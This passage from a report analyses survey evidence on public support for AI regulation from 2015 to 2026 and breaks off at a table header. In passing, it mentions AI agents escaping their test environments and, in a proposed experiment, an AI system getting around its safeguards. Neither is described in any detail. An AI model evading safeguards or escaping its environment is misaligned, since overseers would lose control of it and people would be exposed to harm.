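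Even voters who cared about AI often had no clear way to vote on it. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked which party people agreed with on twelve subjects. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, the next highest share. Another 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. AI may have moved few votes partly because the parties had not given voters a clear choice on it, and that could change without a disaster.

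Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is what the view predicts. But it also judged that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done badly, that groups favouring safety rules had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The groups' records are hard to interpret, because in a year of large Democratic gains a group's success depends a great deal on which candidates it backed.

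The prospect of legislation is harder to explain on this view. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, after candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. If it does, an election that was mostly about prices and Trump will have opened a policy window, as Kingdon thought a change of power could. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. If Congress passes binding safety rules before a major incident, the view will have been wrong that politicians would wait for one, though right about voters' priorities.

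## What separates people who want AI regulated from those who do not

Voters' priorities show how much AI regulation matters to them, but not why they support it. To compare supporters with everyone else, several research teams have asked the same people whether they support rules, how dangerous they think AI is and whom they trust.

### Seven countries

The largest of these surveys, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), covers 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey firm Dynata questioned at least 2,000 people in each country in December 2025. They were volunteers from online panels, though Dynata matched them to the population by age, gender and education.

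Respondents rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4. Lundgren and Tallberg then used regression, which estimates how much answers to a question differ between people who differ in one trait but are alike in the other traits measured.

| Trait | Compared with | Difference in support (points) |
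|---|---|---|
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| Sees AI as a risk | Sees AI as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| Got all three factual questions about AI right | Got at least one wrong | +0.26 |
| High trust in technology firms | Low trust | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| High trust in government | Low trust | +0.12 (could be chance) |
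| Left-wing views | Centrist views | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| Right-wing views | Centrist views | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Sees AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity | Sees AI as an opportunity | −0.21 |

Perceived risk predicted support for regulation better than any other belief, which is consistent with people responding to the kind of risk AI poses. But education, income and age mattered about as much. All the traits and country of residence together explained only 15% of the variation in support.

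Most surprisingly, people who saw AI as an opportunity were more in favour of regulation than people who saw it as neither a risk nor an opportunity (last row). Some of those in the middle probably had no opinion and chose the midpoint on both questions. Support falls and then rises as perceived risk increases, so the simple correlation between the two is only 0.11. Support correlated more strongly with wanting one's country to work with others on global problems (0.23).

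Perceived risk does not explain the differences between countries either. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, yet they agreed most strongly that it requires regulation. They also gave high ratings to almost every proposal in the survey, so their strong agreement may partly reflect how they use rating scales.

Occupation made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that fear of losing one's own job drives demand, because the analysis used only four broad groups of occupations, and one group can include both people whose work AI is replacing and people whose work it is not.

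### Choosing between two proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents saw nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both.

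The software chose each proposal's features at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments or to apply internationally. Any difference in how often people picked the two kinds of proposals must therefore come from the safety purpose or from chance. People picked safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often, roughly four times the gap on either of the other two features.

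That figure understates the preference, because in 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so half the proposals in those pairs won whatever people thought of that purpose. A 12-point gap overall implies that people chose safety about 61% of the time when the choice was between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation (points) | Governments over firms (points) |
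|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | +10.5 |
| Britain | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0* |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | +1.6* |

An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance. The first two columns of figures don't match. People in China agreed most that AI requires regulation but barely preferred safety to innovation, so many of them may have been thinking of rules that help the industry grow in an orderly way. A large majority can therefore support "regulation" without a majority supporting safety rules.

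The same mismatch appears within countries. More education and higher income were both associated with more agreement that AI requires regulation, but people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job preferred safety 8.5 points less strongly than people with none of these. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Left–right political views made no difference.

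The experiment did not measure how many people want no rules at all, because every option was a form of regulation. The only trade-off it included for choosing safety was giving up a proposal to promote innovation. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

### When the proposal is a slowdown or a ban

People can agree that AI requires regulation without committing to much. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined support for stronger policies, using a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted between May and July 2023. One scale measured support for slowing down AI development, and another measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient robots or AI. Perceived risk was a person's average agreement with four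 statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

Answers to some questions vary more than answers to others, so Bullock and colleagues reported standardised coefficients to make the traits comparable. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. A standardised coefficient is how many standard deviations support rises when a trait rises by one standard deviation and the other traits stay the same.

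People who perceived more risk from AI tended to support slowing it more, with a standardized coefficient of 0.49. If two people are alike in age, trust and every other trait in the analysis, but one scores 4.56 for perceived risk (the average) and the other 6.18 (one standard deviation higher), the second person's expected support for slowing AI is 0.49 standard deviations, or 0.76 points, higher. If the first person has the average level of support, 4.79, the second would have about 5.55.

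| Trait | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for regulation. Age, gender, income, politics and similar traits explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 20% to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

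Perceived risk mattered much more in the American data than in the seven-country survey. Among Americans, each extra point of perceived risk went with about 0.47 points more support for slowing AI, so a three-point difference went with 1.4. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents who saw AI as a risk probably perceived at least three points more risk than those who saw it as an opportunity, yet their support differed by only 0.63.

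Part of the reason is probably the policy. Someone who loves AI can agree that it needs some rules but has little reason to want it banned, so fear is more strongly linked to support for a ban than to support for rules. The question format may also have strengthened the link in the American survey. Nearly all its questions on risk and policy asked whether people agreed with a worried statement or a restrictive measure, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to place AI between opportunity and risk, a format less affected by that tendency.

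### Why the results on trust conflict

The theory of trust implies that distrust of AI companies increases demand for rules. Bullock and colleagues found some support for this, but Lundgren and Tallberg found none. Both findings could be right for several reasons.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in their country's government and in technology companies, without mentioning AI, while Bullock and colleagues combined a question on trust in governments with two on whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People who think rules would work have more reason to want them, even if they dislike the government. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

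The two studies also made different comparisons. Americans who trusted governments tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI systems (0.62) as well, and to support slowing AI less (−0.28). Trust in government went with more support for slowing AI only when Bullock and colleagues compared people who trusted companies and AI systems equally. Lundgren and Tallberg could not make that comparison because they had no measure of trust in AI systems.

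The policies also differed. Someone who trusts AI companies may see no reason to slow them down but still think they need rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's second analysis compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else. Agreement was slightly more common among those who trusted technology firms.

Finally, the surveys took place in different countries and years. Trust in government does not mean the same thing in China as in Brazil. Americans also tend to trust the government more when their own party holds the White House, so many who trusted it under Joe Biden in 2023 would not have trusted it under Donald Trump in December 2025.

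Distrust of AI companies may increase demand for regulation by making AI look riskier, in which case comparing people with the same perceived risk would hide its effect. This fits the American data, in which people who trusted AI companies were less keen on bans, but the link disappeared once Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. It does not fit the seven-country data, in which trust in technology firms had a correlation of only 0.04 with support even before any such adjustment. On this evidence, distrust of AI companies helps to explain which Americans want AI slowed down, but not who wants some kind of regulation.

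### Parties, voters and people without an opinion

A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), suggests that politics matters more than Lundgren and Tallberg found. It used a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the polling firm Forsa carried out for the German government in June 2023. Of those surveyed, 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

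Cremaschi and colleagues analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables its probability directly depends on. A program searched for the diagram that best fitted the data without too many arrows, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and kept the arrows that recurred often enough.

Three variables pointed directly to support for legal requirements:

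- People who thought the European Union's planned AI rules too strict were less likely to support legal requirements (73%) than those who thought the rules appropriate (92%) or not strict enough (93%).
- Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for a left-wing party, 88% on the right and 84% among the rest, including non-voters.
- Support was 92% among people who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media and 82% among those who had not.

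Fear that AI will become uncontrollable affected support for legal requirements only through people's view of the EU rules. Of those who strongly agreed that they feared this, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But most people who were content with the EU rules also wanted legal requirements, so the network implies support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least.

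Cremaschi and colleagues report that views on the EU rules account for 33% of the variance in support, and voting intention for 13%. These figures appear to be shares of the variation that the network can predict, not of all the variation between people. The study's own probabilities imply that views on the EU rules explain less than 5% of the variation in individual answers. The finding is also nearly true by definition, since thinking that planned rules are too strict is already a way of opposing regulation.

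For *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns*, Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025) surveyed about 1,200 people each in the United States and Taiwan in early 2024. Left–right position made no difference to support for regulation in either country, as in the seven-country survey, but party did. Democrats and Republicans both supported regulation more strongly than Americans who supported neither party, by 0.43 and 0.26 points respectively on a seven-point scale. In Taiwan, supporters of the governing camp, which had been the main target of AI-generated disinformation, supported regulation more strongly than people with no party.

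Support for rules was lowest among people who had no party affiliation, had heard nothing about AI lately, or saw it as neither good nor bad. It was higher among people who knew more about AI. This suggests that much of the difference between supporters and others is whether they have thought about the subject at all. The others may include few firm opponents, and their views could still move either way.

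Perceived risk predicted support for rules on AI in campaigns in both the United States and Taiwan. Each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.34 points more support in the United States and 0.50 in Taiwan (standardised coefficients of about 0.31 and 0.45). Americans who saw more benefit in AI wanted slightly fewer rules, while Taiwanese who saw more benefit wanted slightly more. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that both hopeful and fearful people in Taiwan saw AI as powerful, and that people may want rules for anything powerful. This could also explain why people in the seven-country survey who saw AI as an opportunity wanted regulation more than those who saw it as neither an opportunity nor a risk.

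Americans who believed that campaigns strongly influenced other voters wanted more regulation of AI campaigning, while those who thought campaigns influenced them personally wanted slightly less. In Taiwan, support for regulation was strongest among people who thought campaigns influenced both themselves and others.

### People who use AI often

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI wanted regulation more, which suggests that unfamiliarity with AI is not the main reason people want rules. In Bullock and colleagues' data, Americans who encountered AI or news about it more often were slightly less supportive of slowing it down (a coefficient of −0.16), but the link disappeared after controlling for trust. More contact with AI therefore seems to go with less support for a slowdown only to the extent that it goes with more trust.

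Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Some people who use AI also worried about it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen it make mistakes, and may want to know when an employer or a school relies on one.

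### What correlation cannot show

Perceived risk is the most consistent predictor of support for AI regulation, but none of these surveys shows that it causes support. Fear could lead people to want rules. A general dislike of AI could lead them both to call it dangerous and to want it restricted, as the affect heuristic implies. People who want AI restricted for another reason, such as anger at the companies, could also describe it as dangerous to justify their view. All three would produce the same correlation. Bullock and colleagues say their data could not test causes, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues make no causal claim.

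Statistical adjustment helps only a little. In the American data, perceived risk and support for slowing AI had a correlation of 0.60. Trust in AI systems had a correlation of −0.43 with perceived risk and −0.46 with support. If trust in AI systems perfectly measured people's general feeling about AI, and that feeling alone linked perceived risk and support, the two would have a correlation of (−0.43) × (−0.46), or about 0.20. Fear itself could account for the rest, but so could a dislike of AI that questions about trust in chatbots and robots don't capture.

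The arrows in the German network do not establish causation either. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from an opinion to a person's age, and all the answers came from the same interviews. The conjoint experiment does establish causation, but only for the features of the proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned whether a proposal was about safety, but not how afraid respondents were, so the experiment cannot show whether fear causes support for regulation.

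An experiment could separate the effect of disliking AI from the effect of thinking it dangerous. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. One would read an article that described a specific danger, such as a test in which an AI system got around its safeguards, but was otherwise friendly to AI. Another would read something that made AI less likeable without making it seem more dangerous, such as an account of dull, repetitive writing by chatbots. The third would read about an unrelated topic. Everyone would then say how much they liked AI, how dangerous they thought it was, and whether they supported two laws, one requiring safety tests and one unrelated to danger, such as a tax on AI-generated advertising.

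If fear causes support for regulation, the article about danger should increase support for safety tests, even among people who like AI as much as before, and have little effect on support for the tax. If a general dislike of AI causes both fear and support, the article about dull writing should make AI seem more dangerous and increase support for both laws. If neither article changes support for the tests, the correlation between fear and support probably comes from an existing trait, such as a tendency to worry about any new technology.

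In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, alarming headlines raised participants' sense of danger by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation on that scale is about one point and the American coefficient of 0.49 is causal, support should rise by about 0.25 × 0.49, or 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group, or 3,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. That is well under a third of the number who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three studies.

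## What moved opinion between 2015 and 2026

Until someone runs such an experiment, we can also test these explanations by when opinion changed. If warnings created the demand for AI rules, support should have jumped after the warnings of 2023 and 2026. If people are reacting to the kind of risk AI poses, concern should have been high long before 2023. If concern comes from people's own experience, it should have risen gradually as AI spread into offices and schools and began to affect electricity bills. And if support is wide but weak, AI should have stayed low on people's lists of priorities through 2026, since there was no major incident.

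There is little evidence for such a test. Our World in Data, a research publication that charts long-run trends, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI measure it at only one point in time. Only questions that a pollster has repeated in the same words are of much use.

### Before ChatGPT

Americans were uneasy about AI decades before most of them could use it. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports found that 39% expected AI to do more harm than good to society and 20% more good than harm. Monmouth University put the same question to 1,005 adults by telephone in spring 2015, and 42% expected more harm and 11% more good (Monmouth University Poll, *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). When Monmouth asked again in late January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, the figures were 41% and 9% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Between 1987 and 2023, the share expecting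 more harm hardly changed, while the share expecting more good fell by more than half.

In Monmouth polls, the share of respondents who were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. The polls' margins of error were 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the margin for the difference is √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points. The 11-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

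ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the rise in worry, since 60% of the 2023 respondents had heard of it or of similar products, but the rise could have come at any point in the nearly eight years between the two polls. News about AI does not explain the rise well either. The share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI grew from 12% to 35%, but in both years these people were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, so worry must have grown in both groups.

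Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suggests that Monmouth's answers may be more pessimistic than other pollsters' because its definition of AI, which mentions computers that "think for themselves", is rather frightening. Both polls used this definition, so it affects the level in each year but not the comparison. The change in what the words described is a harder problem. In 2015 the question about harm and good concerned a machine that scientists might one day build, but by 2023 some respondents had probably talked to one.

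Public support for AI regulation also predates ChatGPT. Stein-Perlman cites a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 71% of Americans agreed that there should be national regulations on AI. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran a survey in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and later repeated some of its questions with 3,513 people. Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports that the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% between the two surveys. Concern also rose about all six uses of AI that both surveys covered. The comfort question measures demand only indirectly, because someone can find a law reassuring without thinking it necessary.

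Monmouth's 2023 poll found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. This does not necessarily mean that demand had fallen since 2017, because a new federal agency is a more specific proposal than "national regulations", and only 36% of Republicans supported it.

The warnings that scientists and executives gave in 2023 cannot explain a majority that already existed in 2017. But the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both warned publicly in 2014 that AI might endanger humanity, so even the 2015 poll does not show what people would have thought without such warnings. The early figures best fit the view that people respond to the kind of risk AI poses.

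### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Concern rose quickly in 2023. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*.

Something similar happened in Britain. The polling firm YouGov, which surveys volunteers from an online pool, has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in a poll published shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The share choosing each other cause did not rise over those last 15 months. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats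 from robots and AI reached 64%, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. These figures imply about 27% in 2016 and 44% in 2022, so nearly half of the increase came before ChatGPT.

This is the strongest support in the trends for the view that warnings and coverage create concern, but the warnings cannot explain all of it, because ChatGPT appeared during the same 15 months. The fear was not very deep either. Only 17% of Britons said that AI's apocalyptic potential came to mind first when they thought about AI, compared with 52% who thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Britons were also no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

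YouGov asked Americans about extinction both before and after the statement. In early April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Some people objected that the preceding questions, one of which quoted the letter, had suggested the danger to respondents. Days later, YouGov polled another 1,000 people, moving the question about the pause to the end and letting respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned.

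In November 2023, six months after the statement, YouGov (2023) put the question to 1,989 adults and found 43% concerned. The statement had not left Americans more worried about extinction than they were in April. Concern may have risen in June and fallen by the autumn, but two polls seven months apart would miss that. Support for the pause seems to have fallen faster, from 69% in the first April poll to 61% in the second among respondents who saw the same wording. Only about a third of the second sample saw that wording, so the drop is not much larger than chance could produce.

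### A dip and a return

The lowest figure for YouGov's question on extinction was 36%, in a poll that ended on 3 December 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Answers to Gallup's question about harm and good followed the same pattern. The table shows these and other repeated poll questions, with the wording shortened.

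| Question | Pollster or report | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Are you worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race? | Monmouth University Poll | 44% (Apr 2015), 55% (Jan 2023) |
| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | YouGov | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (Apr 2026) |
| Will AI's effects on society be negative? | YouGov | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (Apr 2026) |
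| Does AI do more harm than good? | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) |
| Is the government failing to do enough to regulate AI? | Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) | 69% (Apr 2025), 74% (Mar 2026) |
| Do you want more regulation of AI? | Navigator Research | 60% (Dec 2025), 66% (Oct 2026) |
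| Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? (Britain) | Greenberg | 62% (2022), 72% (later survey) |

AI did not become safer in 2024, so the dip in concern suggests that some of the alarm of 2023 depended on the news and faded with it, as the amplification view would predict. The later rise is harder to attribute to warnings. Most of it came in the first half of 2025, when no public warning matched the scale of the extinction statement. YouGov's two measures then barely moved between June 2025 and April 2026, so the rise had ended or paused before the events of 2026 began.

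Young adults account for a large part of the change. In 2023, 30% of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, and in 2026 it was 47%. If this group makes up about a fifth of adults, the figure for everyone older was roughly 42% in 2023, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Young adults therefore went from the least worried group to the most worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) also reports rising worry among young adults as late as June 2026.

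The change among young people supports the view that people object to harms they know, since many of them use AI in their studies and are looking for their first jobs. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Even so, the worry is more about the future than about anything that has happened to them. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 2% of adults said they had lost a job, hours or pay to AI. The share of workers who feared such a loss barely changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in April 2026. However, Quinnipiac, which asks whether AI may make people's jobs obsolete, recorded an increase from 24% in May 2023 to 30% in March 2026.

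Some of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. When the share of people in Quinnipiac's polling who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, the share who expected more good fell by only four, and the share without an answer fell from 18% to 11%. *As AI Becomes Mainstream Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), from Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, describes the same process over a longer period. In 2020, about 52% of Americans agreed more with a statement about AI's potential to improve life, and 33% agreed more with one about its risks, such as job loss and loss of privacy. By 2026 the shares were 43% and 49%, and fewer people were unsure.

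The return of concern also has a political side. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Neither dread nor experience of harm explains this difference. Politics might, because President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, which gives people who distrust him a reason to take the other view.

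### The same people, four months apart

The best evidence on what changed in 2026 comes from two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The surveys form a panel study because 1,241 people, 93% of the first group, took part in both.

| Answer | Feb–Mar | June–July | Change in totals (95% interval) | Change within the same people (95% interval) |
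|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Supports new data centres in own area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Government regulation of AI so far: too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government regulation of AI so far: too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
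| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

If an interval includes zero, chance alone could have produced the change. The intervals for people surveyed twice are narrower because each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones. Someone who is always suspicious of new technology is suspicious in both surveys, so that trait cancels out.

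Opposition to data centres rose broadly, from 57% to 69% among Democrats, from 39% to 54% among Republicans, and from 48% to 60% among the heaviest users of AI. The survey could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, and such a shift can happen within four months when the subject is a building nearby. Support for more regulation rose less, if at all, with the upper end of the interval at about seven points.

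The width of the intervals also gives a rough idea of how many people changed their answers. If weighting reduces the precision of these changes by as much as it does for the second survey as a whole, about 27% of the panel moved into or out of the "too little" answer on regulation, roughly 15% towards it and 12% away from it. A similar share, about 26%, changed sides on data centres, but 19% moved towards opposition and only 7% away. The changes on regulation nearly cancelled out, as they would if many respondents had no firm view and answered a little differently each time.

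The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys is a measure of how stable those answers were. It was 0.66 for how often people used AI, 0.64 for their expectation of its impact on the country, 0.56 for how much they had heard about it, and 0.55 for their view of local data centres. Even the figure for AI use, which is a fact about people's own lives, was well below 1, partly because people remember and answer imprecisely. By that standard, expectations of AI's impact were quite stable, and most people did not make them up on the spot.

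They published no such correlation for the regulation question, but the estimate above implies about 0.4 for the "too little" answer. Answers with only two values usually correlate less than graded ones, but the same method gives about 0.5 for opposition to data centres, so views on regulation seem less settled than views on data centres. This is some evidence that support for regulation is wide but weak.

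### The events of 2026

The panel was surveyed before and after the first of the year's three notable events. In April, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, as the research group Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The decision alarmed security specialists, but the wider public seems to have paid little attention. The share of Annenberg's respondents who had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI was 45% before it and 43% after it. The panel's small change in opinion on regulation is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a more widely noticed warning.

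The panel is less useful for measuring how opinion responded to the escapes of AI agents from their test environments, which OpenAI began to disclose in July. Annenberg completed 652 of the second round's 1,320 interviews by 28 June and the rest between 7 and 19 July, so at least about half of the respondents answered before the disclosure.

In September the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, and many pollsters then surveyed the public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University's September poll found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above the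 45% YouGov found in April, but Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten human survival" is a milder claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race". The Express Tribune, CBS News and Quinnipiac results have no earlier readings to compare them with.

Opinion mostly looks steady where earlier polls are available for comparison. Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The two polls used the same question, and all three events happened between them. The belief that AI is moving too fast was also common before any of the events. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters said so. The 64% that Labow reported from late September covers all adults and comes from a different pollster, so the five-point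 gap is weak evidence of a rise.

The exception is YouGov, whose *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September. Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after the same week of warnings. Worry about AI's dangers may therefore have risen in September while people's expectations for their own lives stayed the same. Similarly, the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made catastrophe seem a little more possible but did not change most other answers.

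Americans' views changed most in the priority they gave AI. In December 2025, 7% placed it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Navigator Research found 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue it tested. The agents' escapes were already public by August, but ten points of the 14-point rise came later. These near misses therefore seem to have contributed less than the executives' appeals or the election campaign, in which candidates argued about data centres and jobs. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation rose by only six points.

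Defenders of the amplification view would expect this pattern if warnings mainly affect what people think about. It fits poorly with the view that only a disaster can make AI a priority, although AI, at 21%, was still far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%.

### What before-and-after polls cannot prove

A slow drift that had begun by 2025 and continued could explain the rises in demand for regulation without any event. Quinnipiac's figure rose five points in eleven and a half months, Navigator's six points in ten months and Annenberg's two and a half points in four months, each roughly half a point a month. The Quinnipiac rise was complete before Anthropic restricted its model. Each figure has a wide margin of error, so the close match is partly luck, but a before-and-after comparison that ignores the drift will attribute its effect to whatever happened in between.

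Pollsters could better separate the two by comparing how opinion changed among Americans who had and had not heard of the September warnings, but almost everyone hears news of that size, and the few who miss it differ from others in many ways. Annenberg's data centre question is a partial substitute. It shows how the same people reacted to something else over the same months, but not what they would have thought of regulation in a quieter year.

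Poll timing also biases the results. Pollsters ask about AI when it is in the news, so polls cluster just after alarming events, when any temporary rise is at its highest. Few ask again a few months later, when the rise may have faded. The record for 2023 would look quite different if YouGov had stopped asking about extinction that April.

A survey that happens to be under way when news breaks gives cleaner evidence, because researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. Annenberg's method of interviewing in two halves would suit this well. The halves of its summer survey were nine days apart and had margins of error of about five points each, so the margin for the difference between them is about seven. Researchers could be confident that an event in those nine days had moved opinion only if the shift was more than seven points.

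## How firm the support is when questions, arguments and party signals change

Poll results can stay level for years even if opinion is easily changed, because pollsters usually repeat the same questions and seldom present counterarguments. When a law is actually disputed, opponents describe it in less flattering words, point out what it would cost and tell their supporters which side to take. Researchers have tested versions of all three tactics on people who say they want AI regulated.

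### Answers people make up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, but their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a minority held a fixed view and that most of the others gave more or less random answers, which he called non-attitudes, perhaps to avoid admitting that they had no opinion.

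If a fifth of people always give the same answer and the rest answer at random, the correlation between two interviews will be about 0.2, whether they are two years apart or four. Converse's check for this pattern needs at least three rounds of interviews. Annenberg's panel, in which views on regulation seemed less settled than views on data centres, had only two, so nobody can yet run the check for AI.

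Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, a habit that researchers call acquiescence. In an American experiment in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 60% did. They asked others about the reverse statement, and about 57% agreed. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. Pollsters can avoid this problem by asking people to choose between two positions.

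### An advocacy group's poll

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for rules on advanced AI, asked questions in several formats in one poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The respondents were volunteers from online panels. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

| Format | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
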